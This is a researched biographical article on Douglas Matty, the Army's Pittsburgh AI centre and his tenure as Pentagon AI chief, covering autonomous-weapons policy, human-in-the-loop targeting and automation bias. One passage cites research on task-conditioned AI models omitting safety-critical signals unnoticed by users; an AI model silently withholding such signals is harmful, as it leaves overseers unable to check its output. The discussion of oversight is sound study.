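# Douglas Matty and the Pentagon's adoption of AI

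## Matty's career and the office he led

Douglas Matty is a retired US Army officer and engineer who was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) from April to December 2025. The CDAO is responsible for the Department of Defense's use of data, analytics and AI, and the title also refers to the office that official leads. In 2025 the office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply the US military with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, though formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.

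### From air defence to AI

Matty earned a degree in computer engineering at West Point, the Army's academy, and spent about 30 years as an officer. According to his official biography, the Department of War's *Douglas “Doug” Matty*, he served in air defence artillery, the branch that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and in operations research, which uses mathematical models to help commanders make decisions. He also earned master's degrees in applied mathematics, with a minor in cryptography, and in national security studies.

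Many of his later posts were staff jobs. According to an internal email quoted in DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO*, he was an analyst at Army headquarters and an assistant professor of mathematical sciences, worked in the Army's office for business transformation, and served with the US command in Iraq, the Joint Staff and Cyber Command. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that he was a deputy director of the Cyber Command group that develops new capabilities.

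Matty wrote his doctoral thesis in engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on defence procurement. *Stakeholder salience influence on bureaucratic program enterprise value creation* (2011) begins with 2009 figures showing that two-thirds of major weapons programmes had to report budget overruns and that deliveries were running almost two years late. Matty argued that traditional systems engineering had failed to improve defence acquisition and had produced a bureaucracy too complex to adapt. To explain why that bureaucracy resists reform, he proposed a framework that treats the shifting importance of different stakeholders as part of the system and as an influence on what a programme delivers. Although the thesis is about weapons buying, not AI, it is relevant to his later job because the CDAO's duties included removing institutional barriers to new technology.

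His AI work began in 2018, when he became deputy director of the Army AI Task Force in Pittsburgh. MeriTalk reports that he was its director from September 2020 to December 2022, and the department credits him with founding the Army AI Integration Center that grew out of it. As director he belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service, but the email lists his time as deputy director among his military assignments, so he seems to have left uniformed service at about the time he became director.

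After the Army, he was an adjunct engineer at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and worked at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The Department of War gives his title at Huntsville as director of research for AI and autonomy, while MeriTalk reports that he directed AI for "contested logistics", the supply of forces under attack. He came to the Pentagon from the university in April 2025.

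He left eight months later to work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence shield for the United States (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, 2025). He had already served in missile defence as an officer. Little about his work on Golden Dome is public.

### What the office builds and what it coordinates

In 2018 the Pentagon set up a central AI organisation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under its chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a successor that would report directly to her. Hicks later said the change was meant to produce an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

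The new office, which reached full strength in 2022, combined four bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; the Defense Digital Service, a team that tackled urgent software problems; the office of the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a data platform that had started in the comptroller's office. DefenseScoop has also counted Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, among the merged bodies. The lists probably differ because the new office took over only part of Maven. Craig Martell, who first led the office, mentioned only Maven's projects outside geospatial intelligence (the analysis of imagery and maps) in *Statement for the Record*, his 2024 written testimony to a House subcommittee.

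Martell told the subcommittee that most officials at his level worked almost entirely on policy, while his office also had orders "to do and deliver". Its largest product was Advana, which then had more than 100,000 users across the department. The office ran experiments in which commands around the world shared live data over operational networks. It also tested software that let a Reaper drone identify objects in its own video, so that it could send less video over a weak connection. The office had faster ways to buy technology than ordinary defence contracts, including an online marketplace where companies pitched products by video. Of 419 submissions, 119 passed the office's screening and 13 led to awards.

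However, the office could only influence most military AI, because the armed services, combatant commands and defence agencies develop and field their own systems. The CDAO wrote the department-wide strategy, issued guidance, offered shared tools for testing and labelling data, and tried to spread what had worked in one place to others. Its authority over data was also limited, because the Chief Data Officer still reported by statute through the chief information officer, although Hicks had aligned the post with the CDAO for daily operations. The CDAO could buy an AI model and make it available to the whole department, but each command largely decided how to use it.

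Six people have led the office since 2022.

| Chief | Period | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Craig Martell | April 2022 to early 2024 | Technology executive |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 | Defence acquisition specialist |
| Margie Palmieri (acting) | January to April 2025 | The office's principal deputy |
| Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 | Army officer and engineer |
| Andrew Mapes (acting) | December 2025 to January 2026 | The office's principal deputy |
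| Cameron Stanley | From January 2026 | Amazon Web Services manager |

Plumb held the post for about nine months and Matty for about eight, short tenures in a department that takes years to buy a major weapon. Matty also lost rank in August 2025, when the office began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, instead of the deputy secretary. Stanley came from Amazon's cloud business but had worked at the Pentagon before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the appointment in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, MeriTalk reported.

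The office has been renamed since Matty led it. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. On 13 November the Pentagon announced that the CDAO was now the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web domain, and that its programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley and Mapes kept their positions.

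In practice, the new term has changed how much the public can find out about the office. It did not change AI regulation, which would take legislation, or mark a technical milestone. The DefenseScoop reporter Brandi Vincent, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), found that the redesigned website listed only the top two posts, while earlier versions had named more of the staff. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence platform that Palantir built and the office manages.

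### The rules on military AI when he took office

The department's general rules for AI were five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense had adopted in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces them in full. In plain terms they come to this:

- Responsible: people use judgement and care with AI, and they remain answerable for building it, deploying it and using it.
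- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand how a system works and how its makers developed it, and they can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: every system has a clearly defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use for as long as the system exists.
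- Governable: designers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off one that misbehaves.

An engineer could not test a product directly against these aims as written. The directive assigns the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". By March 2024 the office had published a toolkit for checking projects against the principles, though Martell described the process as voluntary. The reliability principle is also a poor fit for frontier models. Testers can measure how often a program with a defined use, such as finding vehicles in drone video, makes mistakes, but a general-purpose model's uses are open-ended.

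Directive 3000.09 is narrower and stricter. It dates from 2012, and the version in force when Matty arrived took effect in January 2023. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

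That phrase entails several duties. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request instructions from the operator. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator what the machine will do and what the human must do, and include clear steps for switching functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate it must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

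Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects, not people, to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming attacks. The CDAO monitors the AI in autonomous weapons, advises the secretary and issues guidance on testing, but it has no vote in the review.

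When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a given action before the system can take it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version made clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides.

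The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, which explained that the right amount of human judgement varies with the setting in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, because a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the deliberation that an air strike on a building allows. But it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging whether a given weapon has broken the rule.

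The two classes of weapon can be hard to tell apart. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a human still chose the targets.

The directive's scope matters more than its wording on judgement for the models that Matty's office bought. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. On a plain reading, it would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan of attack for officers to consider, however much the result influenced a later strike. Agentic AI, which carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, makes this gap more pressing. According to the office's history on the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Organization* page,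 a 2026 project with the US command for the Indo-Pacific was to deploy its first "targeting agents" within a year. Just Security describes it as unclear where such uses fit in the directive's categories.

The 2023 text stayed in force throughout Matty's tenure. The first order to revise it came in 2026, after he left. Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum, apparently the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period would have ended in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version exists. Since the 2023 text incorporates the five principles, a rewrite could also change how they apply to weapons.

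Congress may settle some of this by statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

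## Building the Army's AI centre in Pittsburgh, 2018 to 2022

Army Secretary Mark Esper ordered the creation of the Army AI Task Force in a directive of 2 October 2018, Inside Defense reported. It was part of Army Futures Command, a headquarters the Army had opened in Austin, Texas, that summer to modernise its equipment. Matty (2020) listed the Task Force's duties in slides for a talk. It had to find the Army's existing machine-learning projects and work out how to expand them, set up a test bed, plan how to manage specialist staff, and review policies that held up the use of AI. It also had to support the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

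General John Murray, who led Futures Command, announced in November 2018 that the Task Force would have its main office at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The university had a leading computer science programme and a long record of building robots for the military. Breaking Defense noted that it also had ties to civilian companies at a time when some, including Google, refused to work directly with the armed forces. Brig. Gen. Matt Easley, the Task Force's first director, said the Army wanted to focus on a few universities instead of scattering a little money across many. "We're not starting from zero," Matty said in Sheftick's *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (2019). The team moved into Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, which already held equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a university manager told The Washington Times (2019) that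 this was one reason the Army had come.

Easley worked near the Pentagon, while Matty, then a colonel and deputy director, ran the small Pittsburgh office. In March 2019, *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* (Kimmons, 2019) reported that the Task Force had filled half of about 16 planned posts. That October, only seven Army staff had offices in Pittsburgh. About a year after the directive, the Army moved the Washington staff there. Army leaders visited in March 2020 and decided to enlarge the organisation. Matty told Jonathan Kersting in the podcast episode *Ep. 49* that it had roughly tripled from 15 or 20 people. But he also said that the Army had approved the growth only late that summer and that recruitment was just beginning, so he was probably counting planned posts.

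Matty became director on 28 August 2020. The organisation was still called the AI Task Force when Breaking Defense interviewed him in May 2021. By October it had become the Army AI Integration Center (AI2C), according to *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* (Park, 2021).

Matty was one of several people who built the centre, although his official biography calls him its founder. Esper ordered the creation of the Task Force, and Easley directed it for almost two years. Matty ran the Pittsburgh office from the early days, then led the whole organisation as it grew and was renamed AI2C. He was the first to direct it under that name.

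### Four projects and what came of them

Matty told Fox News in 2019 that Esper's directive gave the Task Force four projects. One concerned personnel. Army branch managers decide which officer goes to which post, and Major Kevin Goulding was writing software to propose a set of assignments based on officers' education and experience. He told Sheftick that the software would not replace the managers.

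Another project aimed to predict when Black Hawk helicopters would need maintenance. The Army had already spent 15 years collecting sensor data on the condition of its vehicles and aircraft. The Task Force wanted algorithms that could forecast faults further ahead, eventually for individual helicopters, and then recommend how to get the parts.

The other two projects were closer to combat. Long-range guns and missiles can hit targets well beyond what troops can see, so the Army needs another way to find them. Matty told Kersting that an Army officer, while placed with a company that photographed farmland by satellite, had seen a military use for the method. The Task Force trained a model to pick out road construction and particular types of equipment so that analysts did not have to search the images frame by frame.

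The project for the Army's next combat vehicles was Aided Threat Recognition. Ferraris (2020), in *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield*, described a network of air and ground vehicles whose sensors identify and locate objects. The vehicles radio the results to a common operating picture, a shared map of the battlefield. Software then recommends which threats soldiers should deal with first. In January 2020 the team spent five days at a base in California collecting images to train the system.

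The Task Force worked in cycles of 60 to 90 days. A team built something, tested it, gave it to soldiers, collected their comments and started again. The short cycles were a deliberate break with the slow procurement Matty had criticised in his thesis. "We're trying to solve the maze backwards," he told The Washington Times, meaning that the team began with what the Army needed and then looked for the technology.

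He told Kersting that the Task Force had delivered working capabilities in all four projects in less than a year from spring 2019, some as parts of existing systems and some as new ones. He did not name the systems or say how many units used them. Park, who worked at the centre, reported that one system went from concept to working version in ten months. No outside evaluation of the four projects appears to be public. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (August 2025) described soldiers still searching video from small drones by eye while Army researchers worked to automate the task. That work involved a different laboratory and vehicle, so it is weak evidence about Matty's project, but automated recognition had clearly not become standard across the Army.

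### Training soldiers to build and use AI

Matty considered people as important as software. He told Kersting that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel set up by Congress, saw the most room for improvement in the workforce. The Task Force divided the people it wanted to train into four groups.

| Group | Training | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Course on managing data, for generals and senior civilians and later for teams from Army commands | No public figure |
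| AI scholars | Master's degree at Carnegie Mellon, then two to three years of work at AI2C | 25 in the first class, which graduated in 2022 |
| AI technicians | Course at Carnegie Mellon, at first 16 weeks and later 32 | 59 trained by 2024 |
| AI users | Course for soldiers and civilians who will work with the tools | No public figure |

The first scholars were 20 officers and five civilians, according to Army Futures Command's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020). Chapman's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* (2022) reports that they celebrated their graduation alongside 16 technicians from the technician programme's second class. These are small numbers for the US Army, but both groups were meant to be specialists who would build systems and advise others.

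The technicians' course has been studied most closely. Savelka, Kultur and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Technicians* that in 2020 the Army had only loosely defined the job, which was mainly to keep cloud computing systems running. The role grew to include preparing data and helping to develop AI, so the course doubled in length and gained a final project inside AI2C. Trainees' performance, knowledge and confidence improved over the four years. However, the content changed so much that scores from different years are not directly comparable, and the evaluators came from the university that ran the training. In 2023 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined AI workforce planning across the Pentagon, but not the Pittsburgh courses.

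The scholars' careers may have suffered. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argued that they arrive at AI2C with no performance ratings for their two years of graduate school. Their first ratings as captains then come from a unit full of other strong officers, where commanders can give only some of them the top mark. Those who get the second-best mark go before the promotion board with few other ratings in their files. If that is right, the Army was discouraging the officers it had paid to train. The programmes continued after Matty left, and FedTech's *Tech Trend 2026* (2026) presented the centre as a model for other agencies, though the technology reseller CDW publishes that magazine.

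### Matty's case for a person in the loop

In 2019 Matty argued that people should stay in command because they are better at complex decisions, Fox News reported. In 2021 he told Breaking Defense that the Aided Threat Recognition trials had shown that "having that person in the loop is not a huge time sink." He was answering the main military objection, that waiting for a person would give the advantage to an enemy whose machines fired on their own. The system had sent soldiers only what they needed to take the next action, rather than all its video or every faint contact. Matty said this had sped up the mission because nobody had to sort through false detections.

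For this to work, the machines must do a lot of sorting before a person sees anything. In 2020 the Task Force concentrated on the common operating picture (COP) for human operators. The following year it added a layer underneath, the "AI COP", in which machines exchange many more contacts than any person could follow. The software compares reports from different sensors, sends other sensors to check, and calculates how likely each contact is to be real. An officer at that year's field trials paraphrased one sensor's request to another for Breaking Defense: "Hey, guy from the air, tell me, is that a tank?"

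Requiring several cues to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of contacts are real tanks, and that each of three cues (a radar return, a source of heat and a tank-shaped image) is ten times as likely to appear when the contact is a tank as when it is not. Before any cue, the odds of a tank are 1 to 99. One cue raises them to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A second raises the probability to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. If soldiers saw every contact with a single cue, about ten in eleven would be false alarms, compared with about one in eleven if they saw only contacts with all three.

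This calculation assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that a false contact that produces one cue is no more likely to produce the others. A good decoy violates that assumption. If an inflatable tank with a heater and a metal reflector sets off all three sensors, the second and third cues add no information and the true probability stays at 9%, while the software reports 91%. Easley had warned in 2019 that enemies could feed false information to AI systems, Kimmons reported.

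The software also has to judge which reports are surprising, since even a certain report may tell a commander nothing new. Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, using the formula log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the event. To invent numbers again, a friendly supply truck that turns up half the time carries 1 bit. An enemy commando team near headquarters, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, carries 10 bits. (Breaking Defense wrote of "bits of entropy", but entropy is strictly the average surprise over all the possible events.)

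A surprising report can warrant little confidence. If one cue of the same strength as before points to the commandos, the chance that they are there is still only about 1%. A filter based on confidence alone would drop the report, while one based on surprise alone would pass on every strange glitch. Under the Task Force's approach, an unexpected report could deserve a person's attention even if the evidence was ambiguous. Someone must therefore decide beforehand how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one attack. Matty said that proven methods existed for relating uncertainty to its consequences in an operation, but the interview does not name them.

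### Timings and errors in the desert

The Army tried out these ideas in Project Convergence, a series of field experiments that began at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2020. In one demonstration, satellites photographed the ground, a program called Prometheus picked out targets, and another called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon to use. An operator approved the choice and a cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Officials claimed that the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the network, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). After the 2021 experiment, Lt. Gen. James Richardson, acting head of Futures Command, told a think-tank event that troops at the Army's National Training Center took an average of about 14 minutes to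 put rounds on a target after seeing it, while the new systems took seconds (CSIS, *Project Convergence*).

These figures partly support Matty. If the whole chain took 20 seconds with a person in it, the person took no more than that. But the officials gave no separate time for human approval and no comparison with the same system firing by itself, so it is unclear whether approval took up a small part of the 20 seconds or most of it. Very quick approval also has a drawback, because a person with only a few seconds can do little more than accept the machine's recommendation.

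The officials published times but no error rates, although errors occurred. Roque (2020), who watched the 2020 demonstration for the defence publication Janes, saw "multiple misfires". In the Army's own account, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (2020), Lacdan acknowledged that some shots missed and that the network could not support a larger force. The lead analyst of the 2021 experiment said at the CSIS event that soldiers had to rewrite algorithms in the field after the software misidentified targets. Colonel Toby Magsig, who planned that experiment, worried that automated recognition might lead the Army to keep firing at targets it had already destroyed. He also said that Pentagon policy required a human decision-maker for lethal force, which is stricter than Directive 3000.09.

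### When the filter is wrong

Automation bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because it raised no alarm. The person in Matty's system could prevent the first kind by refusing to fire at a false target. The second kind is harder to prevent because the person can't approve or reject a report that never reached the screen.

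The best evidence on whether soldiers follow bad advice is fairly encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets a target to identify, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove it, and a 12-minute survey is very different from combat. More importantly for Matty's argument, the cadets had looked at the target before they got any advice, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice something the software had left out. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the filter could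 therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Participants who liked AI also corrected fewer. A soldier who suspects that the display is missing something has to go and look for it, which is much more work than fixing a label.

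Medicine offers a closer parallel to Matty's filter. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Banovic and colleagues, 2025) studied clinicians who used an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions. Hiding those predictions undid part of the harm that wrong advice had caused, but when clinicians learned that the AI had given no answer, they missed more cases that needed treatment. These clinicians knew that the AI was abstaining, whereas a soldier would not know that the system had dropped a contact. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines similar omissions, in which models assigned a task leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise have reported. Based on earlier work on complacency, it predicts that people would not notice the gap.

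Showing people everything doesn't work either. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day went back to checking data by hand, which supports Matty's point about flooding people with detections. But the same reviewers could not tell whether a run of dull alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold, and a soldier looking at a screen with few or no detections would have the same problem.

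Matty answered in 2021 that filtering was nothing new. A missile-defence radar already ignores slow, low-flying objects, and an F-35 fighter collects more data than anyone ever sees. He compared data to an iceberg that already has "multiple levels below the waterline". This is true, but operators can learn a radar's fixed blind spots. It is harder to know what a filter will miss when it relies on trained models and changing probability estimates. Analysts could check a random sample of the contacts the software had suppressed and count the real threats among them. The interview mentions no such check, and without one the Army could not know how many targets it was missing for the sake of faster decisions.

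### Ethics and trust

Matty's fullest public remarks on ethics from this period are in another interview with The Washington Times (2019). He said that ethical considerations had to be present from a system's concept through its development to its fielding. If they were an afterthought, he said, they would leave a gap that one's own side or others could exploit. Colonel David Barnes, who taught philosophy at West Point, was spending a sabbatical at the Task Force to study the ethics of AI. Matty's 2020 slides included a plan to "embed ethics for AI in land warfare".

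The same article quoted Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. At least 29 countries had backed a ban, while the United States, Russia and Britain resisted one. Wareham thought a treaty was inevitable and said that other nations should not let these military powers limit their ambitions. Matty was talking about how engineers should build military AI, and Wareham about which weapons states should be allowed to have, but there was still a disagreement behind their remarks. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the 2020 trials, told C4ISRNET that the technology to remove the human already existed but that the Army would not do so. The Army based this restraint on its own principles, which a later government could change, whereas a treaty would have made it an international obligation.

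As director of AI2C, Matty talked more about whether soldiers would trust AI. In GovCIO Media's *Army Focusing AI Deployment Around Leadership, Culture of Trust*, he said he wanted them to be comfortable with it and to understand how it worked and why it was useful. He compared AI technicians to master gunners, the Army's weapons experts, because they would advise commanders and recognise when data was flowing properly. The users' course taught people that data varies in quality. Comfort and understanding can have different effects, though. The annotation experiment suggests that people who simply like AI check it less, so a trust-building programme could make automation bias worse. Easley had described more useful training in 2019, when he said that soldiers want to hear that an object is a tank and must learn what to do when the system is only 80% sure.

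## Eight months as the Pentagon's AI chief

Matty became Chief Digital and AI Officer on 21 April 2025. Margie Palmieri, the acting chief, wrote in the email announcing his appointment that filling the post would help the department "accelerate and scale" its use of data and AI in line with Hegseth's priorities, according to DefenseScoop. Matty said little in public over the next eight months. His aims are clearest in his testimony to a House subcommittee in May and a speech to allied defence officials in June.

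### His testimony and his speech to allies

Matty testified to a House committee on 8 May, less than three weeks after he started, alongside Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer. DVIDS published the official recording as *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee* (2025). According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on congressional hearings, his opening statement set out a strategy to enable, accelerate and scale digital tools through common standards, hiring and investment in infrastructure.

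His answers to questions were more specific. Asked how to speed up AI contracts, he said that his office, the CDAO, worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU concentrated on speed, while the CDAO made sure systems could grow without bottlenecks. He also spoke in favour of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a programme to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the US services and their allies so that commanders can work from the same data, and said it was going well under his office.

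Another member asked how AI could work where an enemy had disrupted communications. Matty's answer was "AI at echelon", meaning AI that every level of command, including front-line units, can keep using after losing contact with central computers. This is demanding because the largest models run in data centres, so a unit that has lost its connection needs a smaller system on its own equipment.

Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why the government was cutting National Science Foundation money for universities such as MIT, where Matty had studied. Matty called for balanced investment in universities, federally funded research centres and industry. In the newsletter's summary, he neither defended nor criticised the cuts.

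Representative Eugene Vindman asked how the department balanced the speed of AI with its obligations under the law of war. Matty described a framework of legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, along with cooperation among 16 nations. As paraphrased in the newsletter, his answer did not cover what a commander should do when a legal check would delay a strike, though he may have said more at the hearing. He had been more definite in 2021, when he argued that a person's approval takes little time if software has filtered the data well.

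The 16 nations were probably the members of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum the Pentagon started in 2020. Matty opened its eleventh meeting on 25 June. He told the members that AI had already arrived in defence and that the only question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" they would adopt it, according to the CDAO (2025). This is hard to dispute about AI in general, but it is less useful for deciding on a particular tool, because sometimes the right decision is to reject it. The department's own principles require it to test each system for a defined use, and some will fail.

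### The loss of staff

Matty had told Congress that hiring was part of his strategy, but his office was losing people. In the week of the hearing, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* cited current and former officials who described an exodus of senior and technical staff. It named five of those leaving.

| Official | Post at the CDAO |
|---|---|
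| Garrett Berntsen | Deputy for mission analytics |
| Bonnie Evangelista | Acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance |
| Jock Padgett | Deputy for advanced command and control |
| Matt Strohmeyer | Head of the experiments in sharing live data between commands |
| Jennifer Hay | Director of the Defense Digital Service |

Hay's team left too. The office had not publicly named replacements for any of the five, or for the heads of algorithmic warfare and the Advana data platform. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis". DefenseScoop reported that Palmieri, who had been with the office almost from the start, later planned to leave.

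The total number of departures is not public, and the office would not disclose how many of its staff had accepted the Trump administration's offers to resign early with pay. Across the department, about 22,000 civilians had approval to leave in the first round. The second round closed on 14 April, a week before Matty took over, so he can hardly have caused most of the early losses. Officials told DefenseScoop that people had left both before and after he arrived, some because of the administration's cuts and others by choice. They also said that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been phoning current and former staff to ask about the office's leadership and culture.

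Some of the office's problems were older. In May 2023, DefenseScoop obtained internal documents showing that some staff were deeply unhappy with how senior leaders ran the office. Advana was also strained. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users and far more data than its builders had expected. The office stopped developing it in June 2024 to strengthen its architecture and improve its interface, Defense One (2025) reported.

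The cuts continued in 2025, when the office abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* quotes an official who said this had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. The official would not say where the directorate's people and money had gone, which makes the claim hard to check. The decision came out of the administration's efficiency reviews, and Matty's part in it is unclear.

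In December 2025, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave a different reason for the departures. He told DefenseScoop that the office had once had great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left." He added that AI specialists could earn a lot more in industry.

Michael also said he had not been in the building until 20 May, and by then DefenseScoop had already reported all five departures in the table. His explanation fits at least two of them badly, because Padgett and Strohmeyer had worked on command and control, where the office had delivered results. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) write in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that CJADC2 reached its first usable version in 18 months and went into use around the world six months later. Radha Plumb was Matty's predecessor, so she had a stake in that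 record. Michael's explanation may better fit engineers whose projects had stalled, but nobody has published the reasons individuals gave for leaving.

By December Michael was on what he called a "recruiting binge", and he and his team set aside time every Tuesday to email, call and interview candidates. Recruiting remained difficult under Matty's successor, Cameron Stanley, who said in 2026 that young specialists saw little reason to become government employees when contractors did the same work on better terms (SIGNAL Media, 2026).

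### The August order

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Michael "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. US law uses the same phrase for the defence secretary's power over the whole department. The change let Michael give Matty orders, set the office's priorities and reverse its decisions.

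Until then Matty had answered to Feinberg, who answered to Hegseth. Michael could object to what the CDAO did but could not overrule it. This independence mattered because the office had powers over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) explained. If one of them objected to the office's plans, Matty could go straight to Feinberg. After the order he would normally have to persuade Michael first, and Michael rather than Matty would send Feinberg monthly progress reports. The office kept its statutory duties, but the Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion".

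According to Feinberg's memo, putting strategy, development and use of AI under the department's chief technology officer would deliver working systems sooner and connect research more closely with operations. The memo said the move would also settle who was responsible for the big data platforms in the long term, and simplify management. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's adoption of AI and carry out part of the White House's AI Action Plan. Matty does not seem to have commented in public.

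The memo also gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy with measurable outcomes, and 120 days to recommend who should run Advana and the Maven Smart System, and at what cost. Matty's office had to supply the cost estimates and workforce figures for a review that could have led to it losing its two best-known systems.

Former officials criticised the order at once. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that it signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". He noted that the memo did not mention the office's ties with the combatant commands, which had tested and used its software. Plumb and Horowitz argued that placing the office with the researchers would suggest to the military that AI was still an experiment. They also predicted that the office's projects would now have to go through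 the slow administrative and budget process that had delayed AI before. They argued that the department already had promising pilots and needed to get them into wide use, for instance to draft contracts in hours instead of weeks.

DIU's history gave the critics some support. It too had once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, an arrangement that senior defence officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence". In the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress required DIU's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider doing the same for the CDAO.

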